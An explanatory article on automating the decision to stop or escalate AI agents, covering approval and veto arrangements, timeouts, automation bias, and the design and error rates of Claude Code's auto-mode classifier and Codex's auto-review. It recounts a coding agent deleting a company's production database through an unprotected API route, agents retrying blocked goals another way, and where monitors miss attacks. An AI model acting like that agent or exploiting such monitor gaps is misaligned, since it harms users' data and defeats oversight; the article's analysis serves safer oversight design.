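# Automating the decision to stop or escalate an AI system

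## What does it mean to automate a decision to intervene?

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that acts on other computer systems: it runs commands, edits files, sends messages and calls online services. Whoever runs an agent also needs ways to limit it. A person, or another program, can block a single action, pause the agent, end its session, shut the whole system down, or pass the case to someone for a decision, which engineers call escalation. Each of these is an intervention, an act that limits a running AI system. The rule, sensor reading or classifier output that starts it is the trigger. (A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for instance "harmless" and "dangerous".)

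Machines have long cut off other machines; a fuse, for example, breaks a circuit without human approval. For AI agents, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes software that monitors an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or escalates to a person. Many arrangements lie between those two outcomes, with software doing part of the work of an intervention and people doing the rest. How the work is divided affects which mistakes are possible and who makes them.

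### An agent deletes a database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and the rental firms lost reservations and new signups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the founder complained that Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data.

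Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token (a kind of long-lived password) on the user's machine, and the token gave it access to everything in the account. Railway's dashboard delayed every deletion for 48 hours so that users could undo it, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted data immediately. Railway has since recovered the data, so early press accounts of PocketOS rebuilding its records by hand are out of date. The API now delays deletions for 48 hours too.

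Nobody intervened in those nine seconds. Suppose PocketOS had wanted somebody, or something, to catch the command before it ran. That job has six steps:

1. **Notice.** A person or program registers that the agent has issued a delete command.
2. **Interpret.** The volume holds live customer data, and nobody asked for its deletion.
3. **Decide.** Block the command, pause the agent, ask someone, or let it through.
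4. **Carry out.** The block has to reach the system that would do the deleting.
5. **Check that it worked.** The database still exists and no second command is on its way.
6. **Allow a restart.** Someone settles whether the agent may go on, and with which permissions.

### Stages and levels

Software can take any of these steps while a person takes the others. The standard framework comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, implementing the action) and lets the designer pick a degree of automation for each. The first four steps above match these stages. Checking and restarting have no matching stage, but one can treat them as a second pass through the model after the stop, in which someone gathers information again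 about a system that is now in a different condition.

An older scale has only one dimension. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles when they set out ten levels, running from a person who does everything to a computer that acts alone. According to a later text on the site of the publisher O'Reilly, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't, and they never meant the scale as guidance for designers. People used it that way regardless. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this line of research into five levels for weapons:

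- a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack;
- a program lists targets and a person chooses among them;
- a program selects the target and a person must approve;
- a program selects the target and a person has a restricted time to veto;
- a program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement.

The last three carry over to the database almost unchanged, but Sharkey's case has one program, which proposes an attack, and a person who restrains it. A supervised agent involves two programs: the agent, which is about to delete the database, and the monitor, which is about to stop the agent. "A person must approve" can apply to either action. A one-dimensional scale would put both arrangements at the same level, even though the data stay safe while a person decides whether to approve the deletion, whereas the agent carries on and may delete the data while a person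 decides whether to approve the stop.

### Four ways to guard the database

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, an action waits until a person approves it. For example, the platform may hold a delete command until an engineer approves or rejects it. The engineer might wrongly approve the command after forty harmless requests, because scrutiny declines as a person answers many of them (approval fatigue), or because the request is unreadable. The command that PocketOS's agent sent identified its target by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and an engineer looking at that line alone could not have known that the string referred to the live customer database. The engineer can also wrongly reject a command. Even in this arrangement, software detects which actions need approval, and the person who wrote its list of those actions can make a mistake. If the list covers the dashboard but omits the API,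 actions taken through the API never reach the engineer.

**A person with a veto.** Human-on-the-loop means that the system acts unless a supervising person steps in. The agent announces the deletion, or the deletion just appears in a log, and it goes ahead if the engineer does nothing. The engineer can fail by looking elsewhere or by understanding too late, and the designer can fail by allowing less time than a person needs. Nine seconds leaves little time to react. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports another alleged accident with a coding agent. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second, so a supervisor who took half a minute to react would have lost about 14,000 files. Railway's 48-hour delay also gives a person a veto, with far more time to use it, but somebody still has to find out within two days that the deletion is pending.

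**An automatic pause, then review.** A monitor detects a delete command aimed at a production system, freezes the agent and calls a person. Software detects and interprets the command, makes the first decision and carries it out, and the person decides whether to restart the agent. The monitor can miss a dangerous command or freeze an agent that was doing its job. The reviewer can then compound either error. They may approve a dangerous command after a run of pointless pauses, or keep a harmless agent stopped because the monitor flagged it (automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence). The reviewer has more time than the engineer with the veto because the database stays intact during the review, but this helps only if the pause itself does no damage.

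In a fully automatic shutdown, software completes every step up to and including ending the session, and a person gets involved only afterwards, if at all. Humans can still make mistakes, because they choose the rule, the classifier's training data and the threshold at which it fires. Those choices decide thousands of cases before anyone has seen them. If the rule is too broad, the company may learn of it only when it discovers that the work wasn't done.

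Real products mix these arrangements. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety documentation for an agent that uses a web browser, describes both confirmation prompts before critical actions and active monitoring. For the later version, o3 Operator, OpenAI lists a confirmation before the agent finalises a transaction, a "Watch Mode" on high-risk websites such as email, a monitor that examines the current screenshot and pauses the agent on suspicious activity, and refusal of the riskiest tasks. Whether such a product has "a human in the loop" therefore depends on the particular action.

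Partnership on AI suggests that how much protection an action gets should depend on the stakes, how reversible the action is, and the agent's affordances (what its architecture enables it to do). It lists deleting data among the irreversible actions. In April, deleting data through Railway's API was irreversible, as far as a customer could tell, but deleting it through Railway's dashboard was reversible. Reversibility depends on the infrastructure at least as much as on the kind of action, and Railway changed it without changing the agent.

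### What silence means

Terminology in this area is not settled. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) classifies arrangements by how much a person's input can change what the machine computes. It calls an arrangement "trivial monitoring" when the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. An engineer who must approve each deletion and an engineer who can veto it both fall into this category, because neither can alter the machine's plan. But if the engineer does nothing, the deletion goes ahead under the veto arrangement and not under the approval one.

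Any program that asks a person a question needs a rule for when no answer comes. It can wait indefinitely, go ahead, or drop the action. Whoever sets the rule decides in advance what happens when the person is asleep, at lunch or still thinking. A timeout is therefore an automated decision, even in systems described as human-in-the-loop.

Anthropic's agent software has come with both defaults, proceeding and refusing, for when a person doesn't reply. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* describes a developer's work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked which of several approaches to take, then chose one and continued after 60 seconds without a reply. Older developer documentation, in a copy hosted by jaan-to, says that when a program relays an agent's request to a person, the agent treats the request as denied if no reply arrives within 60 seconds. The cases are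 not quite parallel, because Anthropic's documentation distinguishes requests to use a tool, such as running a command, from clarifying questions, and the developer's complaint concerned only questions. But the wrong answer to a clarifying question such as "should I repair the old volume or start with a clean one?" could make a company lose its database.

Anthropic later changed the default, so questions now wait for an answer unless the user turns on a timeout. One reason to turn it on, which Tsukuboshi mentions in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, is that a user can leave an agent on a long job and come back to find that it stopped to ask something. He nonetheless advises against relying on the timeout too heavily, because the questions let users apply their own judgment.

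Whether a supervisor's silence counts as consent or refusal greatly affects how many dangerous requests are stopped. Let *p* be the probability that the supervisor answers in time, and *q* the probability that an answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. If silence counts as consent, the share of dangerous requests stopped is *pq*. If silence counts as refusal, the share is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*). With the invented values *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9, the shares are 45% and 95%, even though the supervisor is equally attentive in both cases. However, treating silence as refusal also blocks the half of harmless requests that the supervisor doesn't answer in time. An approval prompt that treats silence as consent is really a veto, because requests go ahead unless the supervisor refuses them.

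Refusing an agent's request also may not stop it from pursuing the same goal another way. According to the older documentation, an agent whose request times out will "try a different approach". This is useful when the first approach was clumsy, but a concern when the agent is looking for a way to delete something. PocketOS's agent carried out its deletion through an old API route that bypassed the dashboard's protections.

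Timeouts also show why checking should be a separate step. A Cursor user reported in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that after a timeout the question panel stayed on the screen and looked active, but the model ignored anything the user submitted. Another user, in *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, described up to ten questions arriving at once and the agent moving on before the answers were ready. These are individual bug reports about questions, but if a stop button had the first fault, the engineer would press it and wrongly believe the database was safe.

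### Six ways for an intervention to fail

| Failure | What happens | With the database |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | A dangerous event occurs and the trigger does not fire | The monitor covers the dashboard; the delete command arrives through the API |
| False trigger | The trigger fires when no intervention was needed | The monitor halts an agent that is clearing out an empty test database |
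| Premature trigger | The trigger fires before an intervention is needed, or before the system can stop safely | The agent halts halfway through moving records, and neither database holds a full set |
| Late intervention | The stop takes effect after the harm has begun | The engineer presses stop in the tenth second |
| Blocked trigger | Someone or something has disabled or suppressed the trigger, or it cannot reach what it should stop | A colleague switched the monitor off last week because it kept interrupting |
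| Incomplete intervention | The stop reaches only part of what it should stop | The agent halts, but a deletion that it had already scheduled goes ahead |

Engineers count missed triggers as a share of all dangerous events (the false-negative rate) and false triggers as a share of all harmless events (the false-positive rate). These two totals can differ greatly. If an agent issues 10,000 harmless commands and one dangerous command in a month, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate will produce about 100 false triggers and at most one justified one. Someone also chooses beforehand whether the agent keeps running (fail-open) or stops (fail-closed) by default if the monitor crashes.

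An intervention can fail even when its trigger works. Chiodo and colleagues describe the fire at Notre-Dame in April 2019, where a conventional alarm system detected the fire and sent the monitoring office the message "fire", without an exact location. The employee on duty, who was on his third day in the job, sent a guard to look, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the fire brigade. Detection was automatic, but people had to interpret the alarm and decide what to do by telephone and on foot, and they did so too late. French fire alarms never call the brigade automatically, and this protection against false callouts contributed to the delay.

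### A role and the ability to perform it

Some critics think the vocabulary itself is misleading. In the essay *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that "in the loop" began as an engineering term for a person who could halt a system, and that policymakers then took up "on the loop" in a way that moves people further from the controls. Describing a person's position relative to the loop doesn't establish that they can understand the system, keep up with it or stop it. Leins and Kaspersen contrast present systems with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a malfunction. Petrov had 30 minutes and knew the limits of his equipment. Present systems, they write, decide in milliseconds, while their supervisors grow bored, work over slow network connections and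 gradually lose the skills they would need.

The essay is short and argues more than it demonstrates, but at least one fatal accident illustrates its point about speed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the software predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but first warned the human driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds and bears some of the blame, but a driver who relied on the warning would have had no time to act.

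The part of the objection about speed is easier to answer. An approval prompt without a timeout lets an engineer take as long as they need, and a 48-hour delay on deletions gives them two days instead of seconds. Neither helps an engineer who cannot tell what "3d2c42fb" refers to. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must understand the system adequately, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and have intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. More time improves the overseer's power to intervene but does little for the other three conditions. A company could test whether its own supervisor meets them by scheduling the deletion of a dummy database, telling nobody, and seeing whether anyone stops it.

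## How well do people make the decision themselves?

Anthropic has run a similar test on 1,053 people. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) explains why the company's coding agent no longer asks most individual users to approve each action. A classifier now decides by default whether an action goes ahead, and Anthropic compared the classifier with people to justify the change.

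Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run because only the prompt's text had changed.

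The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that 800 commands were stopped by the classifier alone and 6 by the person alone. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

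Adding a person behind the classifier as a second check would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, about 5% (the "Classifier allowed" column). Presumably some commands are hard for both to distinguish from ordinary ones.

The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them faster from the start. Anthropic doesn't state whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. Fatigue explains only a small part of the low block rate, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

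The test measured only what happened to dangerous commands, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate on this test for the classifier or the testers, which means the comparison covers missed dangers but not needless stops.

### Would people with something to lose do better?

The testers had no stake in the code. Approving a destructive command in somebody else's throwaway environment is less careless than approving it at work, and the founder of PocketOS would presumably have read the prompt more carefully. So the 13.6% catch rate is probably too low for real users, by an unknown amount. But even a large correction would not close the gap. If real users caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54%.

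In Anthropic's usage data, people working on their own projects approve 97% of permission prompts. This is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless. The settings they choose are stronger evidence. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users chose to skip checks even though mistakes could harm their own projects.

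Two other studies also suggest that people often approve agents' actions without close review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey. Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. These are self-reports, and heavy users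 may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents.

Having a stake in the outcome may matter only if the person feels it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation and avoid errors. Still, it suggests that a company can't make somebody vigilant just by naming them as responsible.

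Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. It gains when users let the agent run for longer, and it published the results in its announcement of the new default. Others can use the counts to check the arithmetic, but not the choice of commands. The study needs independent replication.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

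Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to expect them, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a run of harmless ones. The unwanted actions in Yan's study were also milder and more debatable. In the group that approved everything by hand, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was away. But 12 of 34 let it permanently delete an old timesheet without having been asked to. The study is small, has a single author and put nothing real at risk, so its participants had no more at stake than Anthropic's.

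### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic supports the experiment with records of real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions run under the classifier.

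Because this comparison is observational, the users in each mode may differ in skill and in the kind of work they do. For example, people might switch to manual approval because they are about to work on a production database. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval prevented some.

The percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose manual and automatic modes each produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total, but the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones. The shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, and the real flagging rates may be similar in the two modes. Without those rates, the comparison is consistent with the experiment but adds little to it.

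### When people do push back

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission requests. They are evidently able to refuse, because they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work.

Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they spotted a danger, and nobody has planted dangerous steps in plans to see how many people notice. The 39% does measure engagement, and the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests what prompts it. When asked why they intervene, 65% of developers named an agent that had misunderstood the task, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond what they had requested. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Developers mostly step in when the agent departs from what they want, and they know what they want better than any classifier does.

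A plan also describes the work in ordinary language, while a permission prompt shows a command. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. One prompt was a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and even a careful reader can't tell from the command what that code does.

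Refusing a plan also redirects the whole job, which refusing a single command may not do. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools let users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out an approach. Participants adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the time available, the likely consequences and their trust in the agent. The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue.

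Developers who review code carefully do not necessarily review an agent's actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who read diffs, which give them specific line-by-line changes in a file to check, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without close review.

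People also supervise agents in ways other than answering permission prompts. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users were more likely than beginners to turn on automatic approval, but also interrupted the agent more often. These users have moved from checking actions beforehand to watching the agent work, and Anthropic's experiment didn't test how well they do that. Watching gives them time to interrupt a misunderstood task that unfolds over twenty minutes, but not a deletion that takes nine seconds.

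### When a monitor helps the person

A monitor often helps the person judge the agent by flagging some of its actions, and automation bias can then affect the decision. Psychologists divide this bias into two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error when they overlook a problem because the automation didn't flag it, as when an engineer doesn't open the log because the monitor flagged nothing. A person makes a commission error when they follow the automation despite contrary evidence.

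Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

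In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka reports that students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of the same six. Aviation Today (2000) reports these results as 41% and 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The students hadn't overestimated the aid, since they guessed that it caught about 81% of events and it actually caught 94%.

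Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events have the worst consequences. If the events a monitor gets wrong include the deletion of a customer database, its average performance over all events is a poor measure of safety.

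Pilots made commission errors too, not only students fulfilling a course requirement. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights, a warning system gave pilots a false engine fire message. Virtually all of them shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them that they had five other indicators to consult. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

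In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested two remedies. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing prompts a check when a monitor misses a problem and stays silent. Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error, as two-person crews made as many of both as people working alone. A second reviewer for an AI agent may therefore help much less than expected.

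Yan's experiment included a modern version of the same arrangement. For one group of 44 people, a language model reviewed the assistant's 18 actions, let 8 through and escalated the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participant. Participants approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed all 18 by hand. People were not noticeably stricter when they received fewer prompts and saw only the actions the model had flagged as doubtful.

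A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. Yan calls this a gap between preference and commitment.

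### Conditions around the person

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita trace such errors to the user, the design of the system and the organisation. Their *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2024) examines accidents arising from each.

Their example for the user is Tesla's driver assistance. In the first fatal US crash involving its Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. Even Tesla's president at the time had written, weeks before the crash, that he kept missing exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add stronger alerts through a software update. The update came with optional reading and no training, and regulators opened a new investigation the following April.

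Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose software stops pilots from exceeding certain limits, with Boeing, which lets pilots override them. Either approach works when the manufacturer applies it consistently. Boeing departed from its own approach with MCAS, stabilising software on the 737 Max that pilots could override but that Boeing had not explained well to them. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's safety analysis had counted on pilots to intervene, but investigators found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed when it classified the hazard.

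The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are similar air-defence systems, and both can fire without human input, but the two organisations used them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained its crews by rote. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down coalition aircraft, killing three people, and in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents a person had confirmed the target. The Navy left more of the judgment to its crews. In 1988 the AEGIS system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as civilian and climbing. The crew, under attack from Iranian boats, reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Distrusting the machine therefore does not always prevent mistakes, and people who can overrule a monitor will sometimes do so when it is right.

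### Should anyone rely on human oversight?

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks lawmakers rely far too much on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. Permission prompts could similarly let a vendor avoid accountability by pointing out that the user clicked "approve".

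One objection to Green is that he draws a conclusion about people from evidence gathered under bad conditions. Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did, training reduced commission errors, and Kahn and colleagues call automation bias a tractable problem. Green himself cites staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors and grants that some improvement is likely possible. A better prompt or a shorter queue might therefore fix many of the policies he criticises.

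The reply is convincing for commission errors but much less so for omission errors, which neither training nor a second person reduced. It also doesn't undermine most of Green's proposal, which keeps people involved but moves the main check earlier. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit both to public review. By that standard, a company that counts permission prompts as a safeguard would first have to measure how many dangerous commands its own staff block.

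## How do automatic triggers on AI agents work, and how often are they wrong?

Software that blocks actions needs the same measurement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains the design and gives rates for missed and false triggers. The later experiment with 1,053 testers counted only misses.

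### From a proposed action to a handover

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, Claude Code works through up to six steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code through, for instance one that permits every Python command.
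2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because version control lets the user review and undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, goes to the classifier, which is itself a language model. It gives a one-word answer, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking".
4. If that answer is to allow the action, the action runs. If not, the same model gets the same input again, this time with instructions to reason before it answers. Only a second "block" stops the action.
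5. The agent receives the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. The session continues.
6. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and hands over to the user. If nobody is present to ask, the March version terminates the process.

Anthropic has since changed the last step. According to *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, an unattended run with no one to ask no longer ends at the limit. The action stays blocked, and the agent keeps working. Claude Code also denies an action when the classifier returns no usable verdict, so auto mode is fail-closed for each action but no longer for the unattended run as a whole.

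The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because attackers can plant instructions in a file or web page. As a result, the classifier can't trace where a name came from. For example, it could not have looked up what "3d2c42fb" meant in the PocketOS command, but it could still have blocked the command because nobody had asked for a deletion.

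When Anthropic tried other inputs, the classifier did worse on dangerous actions if it also saw the explanations and tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of gates for security-testing agents, leaving out the user's request had the opposite effect. Seven of the eight judge models caught almost no violations when they had a fixed policy but not the request, and adding the request raised the share caught to between 60% and 94%. The results probably differ because Anthropic's instructions treat anything the user hasn't authorised as forbidden, so almost everything looks forbidden without the request, while a list of general prohibitions permits whatever it doesn't mention.

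The classifier can also lose a user's instruction. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, but it relies on rereading the ban in the transcript at every check. When Claude Code condenses the transcript of a long session, it may remove that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must stay in force.

### The error rates of March 2026

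| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases) | Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The synthetic cases are attempts to send private data out.

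The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false triggers but adds misses. It released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the real dangerous ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

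The 17% is the least certain number in the table. Nine misses in 52 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. No whole number of cases out of 52 produces the 6.6%, and Anthropic doesn't explain it; it may be an average over several runs. The set also has a selection problem, because it could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

The false-positive rate is based on far more data, but Anthropic doesn't state whether the 10,000 actions include those that the fixed rules let through. If half of them never reached the classifier, the rate among the actions it checked would be 0.8%, not 0.4%.

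### Later tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had not had access to. Among these, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

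Anthropic warns against applying the 7% figure to ordinary use, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for the strengthened classifier. Any classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more of everything, so without that rate we can't tell whether this one got better at distinguishing attacks from harmless actions.

At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic takes as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false-trigger rate of 0.4% per action, false triggers alone would produce that figure if a typical session contained 26 checked actions, since 1 − 0.996^26 is about 10%. Someone would have to review the blocks to find out how many were justified.

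*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative outside test of auto mode. The researchers used another company's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and a third company's model as the agent, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic ships. Of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval step. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which the harm lay inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval. The runs without approval used a different agent program, which may explain part of each difference.

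Auto mode did badly on the hidden harms because the text of a command like "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the code it runs will do. In the researchers' example, "make clean" deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, then gives a second model a short report. If that model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the earlier copy and tells the agent why. With Caper, 7.8% of the hidden-harm tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of a matching set in which the tool was harmless. Without the report, the same approving model let 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the harmless set. Better evidence reduced both kinds of error, whereas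 moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

The approving model takes a median of 3.2 seconds to judge a command, about as long as it takes without the report. Running the command in isolation adds about half a second if the model approves it and 1.5 seconds if not. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it offers less protection against a command that must reach a live service, as PocketOS's deletion did. The researchers built the hidden-harm tasks themselves, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper works.

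### Reviewing only what crosses a boundary

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs inside a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses it can reach. In Auto-review mode, a separate agent reviews only Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer approach after four of the denials, and the other three reached the user.

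The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved themselves. If all of those requests were harmless, its false-positive rate is 0.9%, which would produce six or seven denials in 720 requests, so most of the seven denials in the illustration may have been false triggers. The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent exceeded its task. It may miss a larger share of real cases, since auto mode missed three times as many real dangers as synthetic ones, though the two sets contained different kinds of danger.

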